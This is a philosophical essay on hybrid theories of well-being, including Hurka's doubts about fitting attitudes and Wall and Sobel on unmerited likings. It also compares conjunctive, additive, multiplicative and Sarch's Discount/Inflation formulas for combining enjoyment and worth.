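Hooker describes a woman who falls into a relationship that she didn't choose and comes to resent. Years later, she sees that it has been a blessing, perhaps the only significant one in her life, and concludes that she was better off all along than she had realised. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker argues that her conclusion, if true, doesn't depend on her having reached it. It would have been just as true if she had died a year earlier, still resentful. Her resentment was a loss to her, but she was also benefiting from the relationship at the time.

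Raz partly accepts this. He requires only that people be free of attitudes such as resentment and self-hatred, not that they reflect on their activities and approve of them. A hybrid theorist who follows Adams on the Channel swimmer can resist the rest. If someone can enjoy a good after the event, the woman's late gratitude may have turned those years into a benefit. Her thought that she was better off than she knew would then be true, but only because she lived to appreciate the relationship. Hooker has to assume that it would have been true even if she hadn't, which is the point in dispute.

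Theories that require desire face a similar objection about health. If someone has no desire to be healthy, such a theory implies that health in itself is no part of his well-being, but most people would say that it is good for him whatever he wants. William Lauinger, who defends a combination of the objective-list and desire theories, thinks that hybrid theorists can answer this objection while respecting the intuition behind it. One way is to point out that the desire is rarely missing. For example, a man who smokes, eats badly and never sees a doctor may still mind very much when he can't climb the stairs.

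This works well for things that nearly everybody wants at some level, such as health and company. It doesn't help with golf or the piano, because many people don't want to be good at either, including Woods in Hurka's example.

### Hurka's doubt about the "subjective" ingredient

Hurka argues that hybrid theories, which are supposed to combine something subjective with something objective, combine two objective things in their most plausible form. His argument relies on the idea of a fitting attitude, meaning one that its object merits. Hooker (2024), in *Fittingness and well-being*, gives the example of a vain demon who will torture us unless we admire him. Admiring him would be very useful, but it wouldn't be fitting because he isn't admirable. Contempt would be fitting, though dangerous.

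We can set out the main steps of Hurka's argument like this:

1. A pleasure doesn't contribute to the special combination just by being a pleasure. Otherwise, eating chocolate while reading a poem would do.
2. The person has to enjoy something worthwhile, and enjoy it for what makes it worthwhile. Someone who is pleased to be reading poetry only because it may impress a potential lover doesn't qualify. So what counts about the pleasure is that it fits its object.
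3. Whether a pleasure fits its object doesn't depend on any further attitude. Pleasure in a good poem is fitting whether or not the reader wants to be a person who takes pleasure in poems.
4. So the pleasure contributes because of an objective feature, and the combination has two objective ingredients.

This argument has a gap, because the attitude may need to be pleasant as well as fit its object, in which case something subjective remains. Hurka tests this with painful attitudes that fit their objects, such as a woman's regret at failing in an important project or a man's shame at his malicious desire. He asks whether combining the failure with the regret, or the malice with the shame, adds some value, even if that value is hard to see beside the badness of everything else.

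If painful attitudes that fit their objects have the same special value as fitting pleasures, then pleasantness has nothing to do with that value. If they don't, the hybrid theorist has to explain why fit makes a valuable combination with pleasure but not with pain. Hurka can't find an explanation. Saying that a positive feeling matches a positive object doesn't help, because regret matches failure in exactly the same way. He therefore prefers a theory that values any fitting attitude together with its object. Pleasure can also be good, and pain bad, but separately, which explains why it is better to be rightly pleased than rightly ashamed.

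I think the hybrid theorist has more to say here than Hurka allows. Many people adopt a hybrid theory because they think that what is good *for* a person must appeal to her. Delight in a poem can be part of what makes the poem appeal to her, but shame can't make malice appeal to the person who feels it. We may respect a man who is ashamed of his malice more than one who feels nothing about it, but it is less clear that the ashamed man is better off. So the alienation objection, rather than the idea of fit, gives the hybrid theorist a reason to treat pleasure and pain differently.

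### What enjoyment is worth when its object is missing

Hurka's argument has a consequence for organic unities that doesn't depend on the painful cases. To find out what a happy astronomer's enjoyment would be worth without her knowledge, we have to compare her with someone who enjoys what she believes is knowledge of the stars but, through no fault of her own, is wrong about all of it. The grass counter is the wrong comparison because pleasure in counting grass is a different pleasure from pleasure in knowing about the stars.

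Hurka's example is Aristotle, who presumably took pleasure in knowing the laws of motion, although most of his beliefs about them were false. Hurka thinks this pleasure was significantly good because it had the same object as a real physicist's pleasure would have had, and because it expressed a love of knowledge, which is a virtue.

Suppose that he is right, and that cold knowledge is also worth something. Say the astronomer's knowledge would be worth 4 to her without the enjoyment, and her enjoyment 6 without the knowledge. Simple addition makes the two together worth 10, without any extra value from the combination. Hurka argues that when somebody has only one of the two, we can't easily tell whether the shortfall comes from the missing combination or just from the missing good. He doesn't claim to have shown that the combination has no extra value.

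But this works only for people who give some value to cold knowledge. Anyone who is sure it is worth 0 can reach 10 by addition only if the deluded astronomer's enjoyment is worth the full 10, which would make her as well off as the real one. Few people except hedonists would accept that. So the argument for simple addition depends on whether Picasso and Woods benefit from their work. If they don't, something like an organic unity is still needed.

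Hurka supports addition by comparing it with taking pleasure in another person's happiness, where her happiness is good and so is your pleasure. He doubts that it is better still if your belief that she is happy is true, and he asks why there should be any further value when the thing you enjoy is your own. Hooker describes a case in which such a belief is false. Three hundred years ago, Amir's sister Nur moved to the other side of the world. She wrote him a few letters a year describing a wonderful life, but she was lonely and miserable. When the letters stopped, Amir assumed that she had died, and he never learned the truth. For years it made him happy to think how well her life had gone.

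Hooker thinks Amir's joy was good for him, and it would be hard to claim that feeling nothing would have been just as good. Mauro Rossi and Christine Tappolet, who hold that well-being consists only of *fitting* happiness, seem committed to saying that the joy wasn't good for him, since Nur's life didn't merit it. But they allow that it adds something to his well-being, because its pleasant feel is itself fitting to enjoy. Hooker replies that it is artificial to separate joy from the pleasure of joy, and that this concession gives up most of what made their theory distinctive.

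The story also shows a weakness in Hurka's comparison. If Nur really had been happy, the world would have contained more good, and simple addition can explain that. But some people will think that things would have gone better for *Amir* too, because his joy would have been about something real. Nur's happiness belongs to her, so we can't add it to his total. If they're right, either his true belief is a separate good for him, perhaps as a piece of knowledge, or there is extra value in the joy and its object going together. Hurka could say that Amir would have been no better off, and he admits that others may not share his intuitions.

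It is also hard to test cleanly whether fit itself benefits anyone. Teresa Bruno-Niño, whose argument Hooker reports, describes an artist called Cocoa who has finished a beautiful drawing. Cocoa might be happily proud of it, or merely glad that it exists, or feel a pleasant sensation and no emotion at all. Bruno-Niño thinks the proud Cocoa gets an extra benefit because pride is the attitude that really fits an achievement of one's own. Hooker accepts that the pride is fitting, but suggests that joyful pride may be more pleasant than gladness, in which case the proud Cocoa is better off because of how she feels.

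### Liking things for no reason

Wall and Sobel agree with Hurka that a theory of enjoying the good isn't really subjective, but they think that well-being has a subjective part and that theories like Kagan's leave it out.

They distinguish two roles that an attitude might play. In the first, an attitude benefits a person only because its object merits it. They compare this to moonlight, because the attitude's value only reflects the value of its object. In the second, an attitude creates a benefit by itself, even though nothing about the object merits the attitude. In their view, a theory has a subjective part only if it gives attitudes this second role.

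The best examples are matters of taste. A man likes two whiskies but greatly prefers the Lagavulin to the Talisker. Neither whisky is better, and someone with the opposite preference wouldn't be making a mistake. Even so, it would be absurd to tell him that a glass of Talisker would be much better for him. Likewise, Ajay's drink does him a little good because he likes the taste, and we don't have to find anything excellent about the drink or his body to explain why.

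In his later book *On What Matters*, Parfit held that our likings for sensations can give us reasons to act, even though we have no reasons to like or dislike the sensations we do. He refused to extend this to desires, and Wall and Sobel can't see why. They argue that if an unmerited liking can create a benefit when a person knows what the sensation is like and nothing of value counts against it, an unmerited desire should be able to do so under the same conditions. They apply this even to the grass counter. A friend who knew she was going to spend the day counting would prefer, for her sake, that she wanted to do it.

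Wall and Sobel consider an objection to calling this subjective, which they connect with Guy Fletcher's work. Perhaps what is good is the whole made up of a sensation and a liking for it. That whole can be good without anyone liking it, so its value would be objective. Wall and Sobel reply with an analogy. Suppose Roger Federer wins a doubles tournament with a weak partner, and would have won with any partner. It would be obtuse of the partner to claim half the credit. Similarly, if a liking creates a benefit whatever sensation it is directed at, the benefit is due to the liking. This seems a reasonable way to use the word "subjective", but it matters more whether unmerited likings benefit people, and someone could agree that they do whatever they call the benefit.

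Wall and Sobel also reject the other half of joint necessity. They think a violinist who refines her ear and develops her talent benefits even if she doesn't enjoy playing. Some people find this alienating, but Wall and Sobel point out that hybrid theorists already accept something similar. Suppose a man cares more about his stamp collection than about his one close friend. Anyone who gives worth much weight will say that the friendship may still be better for him than the stamps. That verdict also conflicts with what he cares about, so it is unclear why a hybrid theorist should accept it but deny that something he doesn't care about at all can benefit him.

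I don't think this argument forces the hybrid theorist to concede. The stamp collector already cares about his friend, and on reflection he may be able to see that he has been undervaluing him. The cold pianist doesn't value her playing at all, so telling her that it does her good is different from telling the collector that his friend is worth more than he thinks.

Wall and Sobel do keep a joint requirement for lives as a whole. They think that great achievements can't make a life good for someone who is in agony throughout, and that no amount of pleasure can make a pointless and debased life good. This explains much of the appeal of hybrid theories without implying that Ajay's drink is worth nothing. They are less definite about lives like that of the achiever who feels neither pleasure nor pain. They have some sympathy with the view that a joyless life can't be good, but accept that enough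 achievement might outweigh the lack of joy.

In a later chapter, Wall and Sobel (2025) discuss single goods, such as friendship, that get their value from both sources. They call these hybrid goods. A good friend merits affection, but so do many people you will never befriend, and some of what makes this friendship good for you may come from happening to like this person's company. Wall and Sobel also discuss choices between options that are valuable in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. For example, a student might find that nothing about medicine and music as careers settles which would be better for her, so a preference she can't justify may settle it. If many important choices are like this, attitudes that nothing merits affect our well-being in much more than minor matters such as which whisky we like.

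### Goods that already contain an attitude

In *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, Fletcher defends a new objective-list theory and claims that it captures a powerful motivation for desire theories. If the goods on the list already include a positive attitude, as friendship does, the theory can capture this motivation without adding engagement as a separate condition.

A list like this can include pleasure, so it can account for Ajay's case. Each good on it can also involve its own attitude, such as affection in friendship, whereas most hybrid theorists look for a single attitude that applies to every good and disagree about which one it is.

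It is less clear what an objective list theory should count as achievement. If achieving something requires only aiming at it and succeeding, then Hurka's mercenary Picasso achieves a great deal, and his painting benefits him even though he feels nothing for it. If achievement also requires caring about the thing for its own sake, then his painting doesn't count as an achievement, and the theory implies, as a joint-necessity view does, that it doesn't benefit him.

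Fletcher also tries to answer the complaint that objective lists are arbitrary. A hybrid theorist might press it by asking why the list should contain only goods that involve positive attitudes. If the answer is that nothing can benefit a person who has no positive attitude toward it, then those attitudes help explain why the goods benefit people, and the theory is closer to a hybrid one than it looks. Fletcher could reply instead that the goods just happen to involve such attitudes, but then it is only a coincidence that the list avoids the alienation objection.

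### Raibley on realising one's values

Jason Raibley drops the requirement of worth instead. In *Well-Being and the Priority of Values* (Raibley 2010), he argues that the trouble with desire theories is that people often strongly desire things they don't care about. A man in a restaurant can find that his strongest desire at that moment is for the waiter to bring the ketchup. Enraged drivers want revenge on other drivers, and compulsive hand-washers want to wash their hands. It is implausible that satisfying these desires is very good for them, even for a moment. Raibley finds a similar problem with pleasure. A person might be able to get intense enjoyment from opiates or electrical brain stimulation, yet find the prospect repugnant.

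A hybrid theorist would say that these desires and pleasures have unworthy objects. Raibley says that they don't reflect the person's own values. On his account, someone is well off to the extent that she resembles an ideal flourishing agent. Such an agent has values, as opposed to mere desires, and actively realises them. She also has the health, abilities and character traits that make her success more than luck.

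This account agrees with hybrid theories about the pianist who doesn't value playing and the man with a daily craving for Homer. It also doesn't need a theory of what is worthwhile, which Wolf admits she doesn't have. Raibley counts this as an advantage because nearly everybody accepts that desires, beliefs and enjoyments exist, while objective worth is much more controversial.

Raibley has since developed the view with Valerie Tiberius in "Value Fulfillment and the Prudential Good", a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics*. According to the University of Kansas article *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest ‘Oxford Handbook’* (April 2026), they take well-being to consist in caring about things wholeheartedly and then realising them through one's own agency. A person cares wholeheartedly when her motives, judgements and feelings are aligned, and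 they think caring in this way is good for her in itself.

Alignment gives sensible results for the three surgeons. Each falls short in her own way because her motives, judgements and feelings don't all agree, and we don't have to decide which one attitude matters.

On Raibley's view, a poor choice of values is one that doesn't work for the person who makes it, and we can often see this without judging what they value is worth. He points out that people can spend money at a casino, on a status symbol or on a family holiday, and that these don't turn out equally good for them. Ambitious lawyers may collect money and contacts for years and never have time to enjoy either. He advises people to find values that suit their temperament, background and resources.

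The grass counter could follow all of this advice. She can easily keep counting, and it may suit her temperament. If she thinks it matters and loves doing it, her motives, judgements and feelings all agree. Raibley could reply that hardly anyone would stay content with such a life for long. But if she does, his account implies that she is doing very well, and a hybrid theorist will think it leaves out what is wrong with her life.

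## How enjoyment and worth combine: conjunctive, additive and multiplicative formulas

Suppose we agree that the grass counter is worse off than a mathematician who loves her theorems. We can still ask how much worse off the grass counter is, and whether she could catch up by enjoying her counting twice as much. To answer, anyone who thinks that enjoyment and worth both matter needs a rule for combining them. Different rules lead to very different answers, even among people who agree that well-being involves enjoying the good.

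Let E be how much a person enjoys an activity and G how much the activity is worth, and pretend for now that we can measure both on scales that start at zero. Here are four simple rules for how much the activity adds to her well-being:

- Conjunctive: E + G if both are positive, otherwise 0
- Additive: aE + bG
- Multiplicative: E × G
- Mixed: aE + bG + cEG

The weights a, b and c are fixed numbers that determine how much each term counts. The table applies the rules to five invented lives, each containing a single activity, with a and b set to 1 and c set to 0.5.

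| Life (E, G) | Conjunctive | Additive | Multiplicative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great fun, slight worth (8, 1) | 9 | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Some of each (4, 4) | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Great worth, slight fun (1, 8) | 9 | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Happy grass counter (9, 0) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Cold pianist (0, 9) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The conjunctive and multiplicative rules are both forms of the joint-necessity view, because both give zero to the grass counter and the pianist. They rank the balanced life in the second row differently. The multiplicative rule puts it well ahead of the others, while the conjunctive rule puts it behind the two lopsided lives, because its scores add up to 8 and each of theirs add up to 9. So a person can think that some enjoyment and some worth are both necessary without thinking that balance is good.

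The conjunctive rule also makes the benefit jump implausibly. Suppose the grass counter's work turns out to involve a tiny bit of skill, which she enjoys using, so that G rises from 0 to 0.1. The benefit to her rises from 0 to 9.1 on the conjunctive rule, but only to 0.9 on the product. It's hard to believe that such a small improvement could make almost all the difference to how well off she is, so a joint-necessity theorist has a reason to prefer the product. Delaney concentrates on the product in *Taking Pleasure in the Good and Well-Being*, noting that the literature discusses it more widely than the additive version.

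### What one more unit of enjoyment is worth

On the multiplicative rule, one more unit of enjoyment adds G, the activity's worth, to a person's well-being. If a woman enjoys playing her cello one unit more, and playing it has a worth of 8, she gains 8. She would gain only 1 from the same increase in her enjoyment of an activity with a worth of 1. On the additive rule, the extra unit adds a in both cases. On the mixed rule it adds a + cG, so she gains something even if the activity is worthless, and more if it isn't.

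What Hooker calls important knowledge is a less controversial example of the same pattern. Woodard points out that its importance depends on both the subject and how well a person knows it. The structure of the universe matters more than elementary mathematics, which matters more than Audrey Hepburn's favourite colour. The value of learning more also depends on the subject, so extra detail about the universe is worth more than extra detail about Hepburn's favourite colour.

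Woodard calls this kind of dependence "holism", and joint necessity is an especially strong form of it. To show that there are weaker forms, he draws two graphs of what he calls a toy theory. The first plots what enjoyment contributes to well-being, with a separate line for each level of worth. The contribution is greater when the thing enjoyed is better, but enjoying something worthless still contributes a little. The second plots what worth contributes at different levels of enjoyment. The mixed rule is one formula for a theory of this kind. Woodard claims only that such simple relationships are possible, not that they are plausible.

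In the toy theory, a person's well-being is the *sum* of what enjoyment contributes and what worth contributes, which may sound like a pluralist view. Woodard explains in a note that Parfit seems to run together two assumptions here. One is that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. The other is that what each part contributes doesn't depend on the other parts. With the mixed rule, we can keep the first assumption and drop the second, by giving half of the shared term to each factor:

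- enjoyment contributes aE + ½cEG
- worth contributes bG + ½cEG

These contributions add up to the total, but each depends on the other factor as well. So we can't tell whether a theory is hybrid just by checking its formula for a plus sign.

### Radical, moderate and asymmetrical theories

The mixed rule can also describe the types of theory that Hurka distinguishes. In a radical theory, a and b are zero and c is positive, which leaves only the product. In a moderate theory, all three weights are positive. In an asymmetrical theory, just one of a and b is zero. If c is zero, enjoyment and worth do not interact, and the theory is pluralist.

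There are two asymmetrical theories, depending on which weight is zero. On one, unenjoyed knowledge is worth something and mere pleasure is worth nothing. On the other, every pleasure is worth something and reading poetry without pleasure is worth nothing, but the best pleasures combine the feeling with an activity such as reading poetry. Hurka thinks we can read John Stuart Mill's theory of higher pleasures this second way. Its formula is aE + cEG. With the weights from the table, the five lives score 12, 12, 5, 9 and 0, so someone who reads great poetry with only slight pleasure (5) is worse off than the happy grass counter (9).

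Hurka would object to using the same letter E in both places. He criticises Woodard's moderate theory for treating enjoyment of a worthless thing as the same ingredient that forms a valuable whole with a good thing. He thinks that only a pleasure that fits its object can do that. We could meet this objection with two letters, P for how pleasant an attitude is and F for how well it fits its object:

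aP + bG + dF + cFG

On this version, F can be high when P is negative, as when a woman rightly regrets a failure. In terms of the formula, Hurka's doubt about organic unities is that once we give a, b and d their proper weights, it is no longer clear that c is greater than zero.

### Balance without interaction

People often prefer the balanced life in the table to the extreme ones. This preference does not by itself support a hybrid theory, because a pluralist can share it by giving more weight to whichever good a life is short of. For example, the formula √E + √G, which is not Hurka's own, gives the five lives scores of about 3.8, 4, 3.8, 3 and 3, so the balanced life comes first.

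Enjoyment and worth don't interact in this formula, since one more unit of enjoyment adds the same amount whatever G is. Balance raises the score only because each good has diminishing returns. The formula also shows why Hurka concedes that balancing may not fully answer the objection to mindless pleasure. A life with 16 units of enjoyment and no worth scores 4, the same as the balanced life, and one with 25 units scores more.

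Evidence for a hybrid theory would have to be a judgement about how enjoyment and worth interact. Suppose a cellist and a grass counter enjoy their activities equally, and then both come to enjoy them more by the same small amount. If the cellist benefits more from the increase, the pluralist is wrong. It seems reasonable to believe that the cellist does, but this judgement is more subtle than the preference for a balanced life, and fewer people are likely to feel sure of it.

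### Miles Davis and Madonna

Chris Heathwood has an objection to hybrid theories that depends on the amounts of enjoyment and worth involved. In the passage that Woodard quotes, we want to reward a friend with the best possible evening. She would be ecstatic at a performance of Madonna's music but would only mildly enjoy one of Miles Davis's. The hybrid theory that Heathwood imagines counts Davis's music as most worthy of enjoyment and Madonna's as only somewhat worthy. If we choose the amounts suitably, the theory implies that we would benefit our friend more by sending her to hear Davis. Heathwood thinks this is wrong, and that it isn't how we think about rewarding people.

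Suppose the Madonna concert scores 9 for enjoyment and 2 for worth, and the Davis concert scores 3 and 8. Multiplying the scores gives 18 for Madonna and 24 for Davis, which implies that the friend should go to the Davis concert. The example is also a problem for pluralists who add the scores, because both concerts total 11 and giving worth slightly more weight would favor Davis.

Woodard replies that some hybrid theories have this implication and others don't. If a theory gives enough priority to how much the person enjoys the music, she should hear Madonna. With the weights in our table, the mixed rule gives 20 for Madonna and 23 for Davis, but doubling the weight on enjoyment changes the scores to 29 and 26. Doubling E doesn't work for the product, because it doubles both scores and so keeps their order. To give enjoyment priority there, we have to raise it to a power. For example, E²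 × G gives 162 for Madonna and 72 for Davis.

The reply works for this example, but Heathwood can change the numbers. Suppose the friend's enjoyment of Davis would be 5 instead of 3. Then E² × G gives 200 for Davis and still 162 for Madonna, so we should again send her to the concert she would enjoy much less. Giving enjoyment even more weight would reverse the result, but Heathwood could adjust the example again. Any formula that lets worth outweigh some enjoyment will give this kind of result for some pair of concerts. A theorist can avoid this completely only by using worth just to break ties, and the theory would then hardly be a hybrid.

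A better reply may be to question the worth of 8 assigned to the Davis concert, since the worth of Davis's music isn't the same as the worth of this friend's evening with it. If she would only mildly enjoy the concert because she can't follow what the musicians are doing, she would take in very little of what makes the music great. If her evening has a worth of 4, the product falls to 12 and Madonna comes out ahead. But this reply doesn't work for a friend who understands jazz well and just doesn't like it much. In her case, the hybrid theorist has to say that the Davis concert might be better for her, and that we give people what they like for other reasons, such as respect for their tastes.

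### One activity at a time, or a whole life

So far each life has contained only one activity. Real lives contain many, so it matters whether we combine enjoyment and worth for each activity separately or for the life as a whole. Sarch's (2009) doctoral dissertation, *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, compares two people who illustrate the difference. Jack gets a great deal of pleasure from reading an imaginary publication called *Trash Magazine*, which is completely worthless. He also has a great deal of success in worthwhile projects, but they give him no pleasure. Jill has the same amount of pleasure and success, but her pleasure comes from her worthwhile projects.

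Suppose Jack and Jill each have 8 units of enjoyment and 8 of worth. If we multiply the totals, both get 64. If we multiply for each activity and then add, Jill still gets 64, but Jack gets (8 × 0) + (0 × 8) = 0, because the activity he enjoys has no worth and he doesn't enjoy the worthwhile one.

Adams and Kagan have to score each activity separately, because they require pleasure *in* the good thing. This gives Jack zero, which seems harsh for a man who has had so much pleasure and success. Sarch thinks Jack's and Jill's lives are about equally good for them, with Jill's perhaps slightly better, and he is content with a theory that treats them as equal. The mixed rule allows a position in between. Applied to each activity, with c at 0.5, it gives Jack 16 and Jill 48. With c at 0.05, it gives Jack 16 and Jill about 19, which is closer to Sarch's intuition.

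Another objection to multiplying totals is that the same pleasure would benefit a person more if they had achieved more elsewhere in life. In Hooker's example, Ajay has a pleasant drink every night before bed. If his achievements came to 20, each extra unit of enjoyment would add 20 to his well-being, but if they came to 2, it would add only 2. It is hard to see why the same drink should do ten times as much good for a more successful man.

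### Zeros and units

Multiplying enjoyment by worth requires scales with a meaningful zero, but adding them doesn't. Twenty degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as ten, because zero on that scale is only the point at which water freezes. Suppose we had placed the zero for enjoyment one unit lower, so that everybody's E went up by 1. On the additive rule, each of our five lives would gain 1 and their order would stay the same. On the multiplicative rule, the lives at (8, 1) and (1, 8) both scored 8 before the shift, but would now score 9 and 16, although neither life has changed.

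The product therefore needs a true zero for both enjoyment and worth. Zero enjoyment is fairly easy to imagine, since people are often indifferent to things, but zero worth is harder. An evening of television might be worth nothing or just very little, and the difference matters a lot when someone enjoys it enormously. If she gets 100 units of enjoyment, the product is 10 when the evening's worth is 0.1 and 0 when its worth is 0.

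The additive rule instead needs an exchange rate between enjoyment and worth. If we measure worth in units half the size, every G doubles. Under the multiplicative rule, every score doubles too, so the order of the lives can't change. Under the additive rule, (8, 1) goes from 9 to 10 and (1, 8) goes from 9 to 17, unless we also halve the weight on worth. Delaney admits in a note to *Taking Pleasure in the Good and Well-Being* that the two sides of the equation have different units, but sets the problem aside. The mixed rule needs both true zeros and an exchange rate, as does the conjunctive rule, which adds E to G only if both are above zero.

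Sarch proposes a way to find the exchange rate between happiness and success in worthwhile projects. A utilitarian might set the units of pleasure and pain so that a rational person would be indifferent between having one unit of each and having neither. Similarly, we could set the units of happiness and success so that a rational person would be indifferent between gaining a unit of one and gaining a unit of the other. To find out which trades such a person would accept, Sarch suggests collecting our intuitions about various trades and looking for a general account that fits as many of them as possible. He notes that it would be circular to define a rational person as someone who always maximises her own well-being. Anyone who accepts holism must also specify how much happiness and success the person already has, because this affects how much happiness it makes sense to give up for a unit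 of success.

A theorist can avoid some of these problems by ranking lives instead of scoring them. Woodard describes a theory by Jennifer Hawkins that combines two subjective factors, how a person feels and what she would prefer if she were well informed. Hawkins draws a line at the point where someone feels so bad that it distorts her judgement, as when a depressed woman believes that everything in her life is worthless. Below that line, her feelings have priority in deciding which life is better for her, and above it her informed preferences do. The theory is holistic, since what each factor contributes depends on how the person feels overall, but it does not require both factors for a benefit.

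One could adapt the idea to enjoyment and worth by giving enjoyment priority in miserable lives and worth priority in tolerable ones. That would explain why great achievements don't seem to make up for constant agony. But if the priority is absolute, then in tolerable lives the smallest gain in worth outweighs a large loss of enjoyment, which is the same problem as in the Miles Davis example.

### Adding one to the multiplier

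Under the multiplicative formula, Ajay's drink adds nothing to his well-being if its worth is zero. The same goes for any pleasure that has no object, such as a sudden warm feeling that isn't about anything. For theorists who want these pleasures to count, Delaney mentions a possible repair, which is to use N + 1 to avoid multiplying by zero. In our formula, this means multiplying enjoyment by G + 1, so someone with 9 units of enjoyment in a worthless activity gets 9 × 1 = 9.

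This looks like a small technical adjustment, but a line of algebra shows that it changes the theory:

E × (G + 1) = E + EG

The right-hand side is the asymmetrical rule we used for Mill, with both weights set at 1. So a theorist who adds one to the multiplier has given up the joint-necessity view. She holds that pleasure is good by itself and better when its object is good, while unenjoyed achievements add nothing to well-being. That may be a good theory, but she should defend it as a theory about pleasure, not as a way to avoid multiplying by zero.

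The effect of adding 1 also depends on the units used to measure worth. If we use units a tenth of the size, a great novel might have a G of 80 instead of 8, and adding 1 makes hardly any difference. Worthless pleasures would then be trivial compared with pleasure in the novel, whereas with the larger units they would be about a ninth as good. The N + 1 repair therefore includes an unstated assumption about how much pleasure is worth by itself.

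### Misery and badness

All the numbers so far have been zero or more, but people can be miserable, and activities can be worse than worthless. Suppose a man's job is to cheat pensioners out of their savings, and he hates it. If his enjoyment is –5 and the job's worth is –4, the product is +20. According to the multiplicative rule, he benefits as much as someone whose enjoyment is 5 and whose job's worth is 4. If he came to enjoy the job at +5, his score would drop to –20.

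Some people will accept the second result. In a passage that Delaney quotes, Adams suggests that malicious enjoyments may even be bad in a way that makes our lives less excellent. But nobody should accept the first. The miserable cheat may be a better man than the cheerful one, and his misery may even fit what he is doing, but it doesn't follow that his job is good for him.

The same thing can happen with theories based on desire. Sarch considers a theory on which a project's contribution to a person's well-being is her level of success in it, multiplied by its importance to her and by its worthiness. He compares two men who smash icicles with equal success and devotion. For one of them the work is dangerous, takes great skill and does other people a lot of good, while for the other it is easy and pointless. The theory implies that the first man is better off, which seems right. But Sarch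 allows worthiness to be negative. If failure counts as negative success, then a man who devotes himself to a wicked plan and fails will benefit, because the product of two negatives is positive. We might well say that failing was better for him than succeeding, but it is much odder to say that he is better off than if he had never had the plan.

The mixed rule reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With c at 0.5, the miserable cheat gets –5 – 4 + 10, which is +1. With c at 0.1 he gets –7, which looks reasonable. This matches Hurka's suggestion that fitting pain might form a valuable whole with the bad thing it fits, although the badness of everything else can outweigh that value. But the shared term grows faster than the others, so a smaller c only means that things have to get worse before the rule goes wrong. If the man's misery and his job both reach –30, then with c at 0.1 he gets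 –60 + 90, which is +30 and would make his terrible life a good one.

The simplest solution is to count the shared term only when enjoyment and worth are both positive. The cheat then gets –9 for any value of c. Hurka would ask why a fitting attitude should add value in the good case but not in the bad one. The hybrid theorist can again answer that being ashamed of malice doesn't make the malice appeal to anyone.

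Misery at harmless things is a separate difficulty. Suppose a woman is terrified of the harmless moths in her flat. If her enjoyment is –8 and the worth of the moths is 0, the product is 0, so living with them isn't bad for her. This is much harder to believe than that Ajay gains nothing from his drink. A joint-necessity theorist could say that terror is itself objectively bad, and that she is miserable about being terrified. But then he seems to be treating the bad feeling as bad by itself, although he denies that the good feeling is good by itself. He may do better to accept that well-being and ill-being work differently, and to require both conditions only for benefits. Woodard notes that hybrid theorists who agree about well-being may still disagree about ill-being.

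It isn't even clear what negative worth would consist of. Delaney reports that Kagan, in a 2015 paper on ill-being, asks what the opposite of knowledge is. If knowledge is justified true belief, its opposite might be a justified false belief, an unjustified true belief, or a belief that is both unjustified and false. The last isn't clearly the worst, since a man whose family has carefully deceived him has a justified false belief, and his position seems at least as bad. Ignorance seems to have zero worth rather than negative worth. Kagan observes that philosophers have explored ill-being relatively little. Until they settle questions like this, they can't apply a formula that includes negative worth to most of the goods on the usual lists.

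### Sarch's Discount/Inflation Theory

Sarch has worked out how to combine enjoyment and worth mathematically in more detail than most philosophers. He starts with the total net happiness in a completed life and the total success in worthwhile projects. He rejects multiplying the two because he thinks happiness without success, or success without happiness, can still do a person some good.

Sarch also rejects simple addition, using a comparison between Jerry and Kerry. Jerry takes an enormous amount of pleasure in *Trash Magazine* and achieves nothing worthwhile. Kerry gets less pleasure from the same sort of source but has some success. If Jerry has 100 units of pleasure, and Kerry has 25 of pleasure and 25 of success, addition makes Jerry twice as well off. Sarch thinks Kerry's success might well make up for the pleasure she lacks. Addition also implies that enough pleasure could make Jerry's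 life as good as we like.

Sarch's first solution sets a minimum level for happiness and another for success. A life that falls short of either minimum can't be minimally good, however much it has of the other. More happiness brings Jerry ever closer to a minimally good life, but he never reaches one. When a person is above both minimums, her happiness and success add together.

This handles Jerry's case, but it brings back the jump we found in the conjunctive rule. Suppose both minimums are 10, so a minimally good life scores 20. A man with 100 units of happiness and 9.9 of success must score less than 20. With another 0.1 of success, he scores 110. Sarch calls this jump strange and prefers a theory that avoids it.

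That theory, the Discount/Inflation Theory, keeps the thresholds but makes their effect gradual. For a life in which happiness (h) and achievement (a) are both positive, well-being is:

h^f(a) + a^g(h)

So happiness makes its own contribution, but its exponent, f(a), depends on how much the person has achieved. The exponent is 1 when her achievement is exactly at the threshold, so her happiness counts at face value. It falls towards 0 as her achievement drops below the threshold, which discounts her happiness, and rises towards 2 as her achievement goes above it, which inflates her happiness. One function that behaves this way, which Sarch gives in an appendix, is:

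f(a) = 1 + (eˣ – 1) / (eˣ + 1), where x = k × (a – the achievement threshold)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and k controls how quickly the exponent changes. The function g works the same way for achievement, with happiness setting the exponent.

Suppose that Jerry's lack of success gives his happiness an exponent of 0.5, and that Kerry is a little above both thresholds, so both her exponents are 1.2. Jerry's 100 units of happiness then contribute only 10, and his success contributes nothing. Kerry's 25 units of happiness and her success each contribute about 48, so she is now more than nine times as well off as he is.

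The theory also handles misery better than the product does. When a person is unhappy overall, failure makes her unhappiness count for more and success makes it count for less. With the same kind of made-up exponents, 25 units of unhappiness might lower well-being by 48 for someone who fails and by only 13 for someone who succeeds. Because the theory adds the two contributions instead of multiplying them, two negatives make a larger negative, and the man who hates cheating pensioners correctly counts as badly off.

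In the later article *Multi‐Component Theories of Well‐being and Their Structure*, Sarch still considers the Discount/Inflation Theory "particularly promising". He calls it a multi-component theory, but it also meets Woodard's definition of a hybrid one, since what happiness contributes depends on success and vice versa. Sarch says in a note that, strictly speaking, what is good for a person is the whole state of being happy to some degree and successful to some degree. But because he works with total happiness and total success, it makes no difference whether a person enjoys her success, so the theory isn't a version of enjoying the good.

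The exponents also shrink small numbers. Raising 0.2 to the power of 1.8 gives about 0.06, so a person with very little happiness loses most of it through "inflation". Sarch adds a separate rule for numbers between –1 and 1 to deal with this. But whether someone's happiness comes to 0.2 or 200 depends on the units, so the choice of units affects how the theory treats her.

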